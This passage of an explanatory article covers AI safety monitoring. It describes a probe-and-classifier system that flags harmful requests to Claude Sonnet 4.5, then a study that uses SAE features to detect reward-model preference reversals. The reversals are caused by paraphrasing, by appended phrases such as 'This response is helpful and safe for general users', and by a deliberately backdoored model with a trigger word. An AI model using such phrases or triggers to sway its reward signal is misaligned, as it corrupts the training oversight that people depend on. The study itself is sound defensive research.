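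They tuned the relative weights of the probe and the second classifier to minimise successful attacks on the test set. The bias from this should be small, because they tuned only a single number and equal weights did almost as well.

The researchers measured false alarms on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the thresholds of two earlier systems, built from language models instead of probes, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, these systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Refusing less than the target means fewer false alarms for users, but it may also mean that the systems catch fewer harmful requests than they could.

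In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At the hypothetical base rate of 1 in 10,000, a million conversations would contain 100 harmful ones. The probe would send 55,000 conversations to the second classifier and the system would flag 500, so at most 20% of flags could be correct, which is still far better than the 0.9% in the earlier example. The improvement comes from the second classifier, which allows the probe to raise many false alarms without the system refusing many users.

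### Detecting unstable preferences

SAE features can also be used to monitor a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks for cases where a reward model prefers the better of two responses until someone changes the wording without changing the meaning. The researchers caused these reversals by having GPT-4o paraphrase both responses or by adding phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. They also tested a deliberately corrupted reward model that reversed its preferences when the prompt contained a trigger word.

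Their classifier used SAE features from layer 12 to distinguish altered pairs from the originals. For paraphrases of responses from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, its AUC on held-out pairs was at least 0.98 for all four reward models, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 when it used raw activations. The researchers report that the advantage also held for kinds of alteration the classifier had not been trained on.

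Selection bias cannot explain results this strong on separate data, but a stylistic confound might. GPT-4o wrote the altered responses but not the originals, so the classifier may be partly detecting GPT-4o's style. Adding paraphrases that leave the reward model's preference unchanged would show whether the classifier detects instability or only rewriting.

The researchers also tried two ways to repair the reward model. The first screens for the features whose activation rises most when the text changes, and suppresses them. The second keeps every feature and learns a small correction to the reward. In their conference abstract for *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, they say these methods generalise to tasks beyond the data used for calibration. Their evidence is accuracy on RewardBench 2 after a repair, which they measured for two datasets and two kinds of alteration. The results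 for the two strongest reward models were:

| Reward model | Before repair | After suppressing features | After learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 80.4–81.4% | 86.4–87.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 57.9–59.8% | 82.6–84.3% |

The claim holds for the learned correction but not for suppression, which lowered the Qwen model's score by more than 20 points. The screen may not be the cause, since the losses were almost identical across four settings that each screened for their own features. A more likely cause is that all four replaced the model's activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of them. Running the model on the reconstruction without suppressing any features would show whether this caused the losses.

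RewardBench 2 tests whether a repair damages the reward model elsewhere, so it doesn't measure whether the repair fixes unstable preferences in new data. Even on held-out pairs from the harmlessness dataset, the learned correction restored only 21% of the preferences that paraphrasing had reversed in the Llama model and 33% in the Qwen model. It restored a much larger share of the preferences that added phrases had reversed, 81% in Llama and 95% in Qwen.
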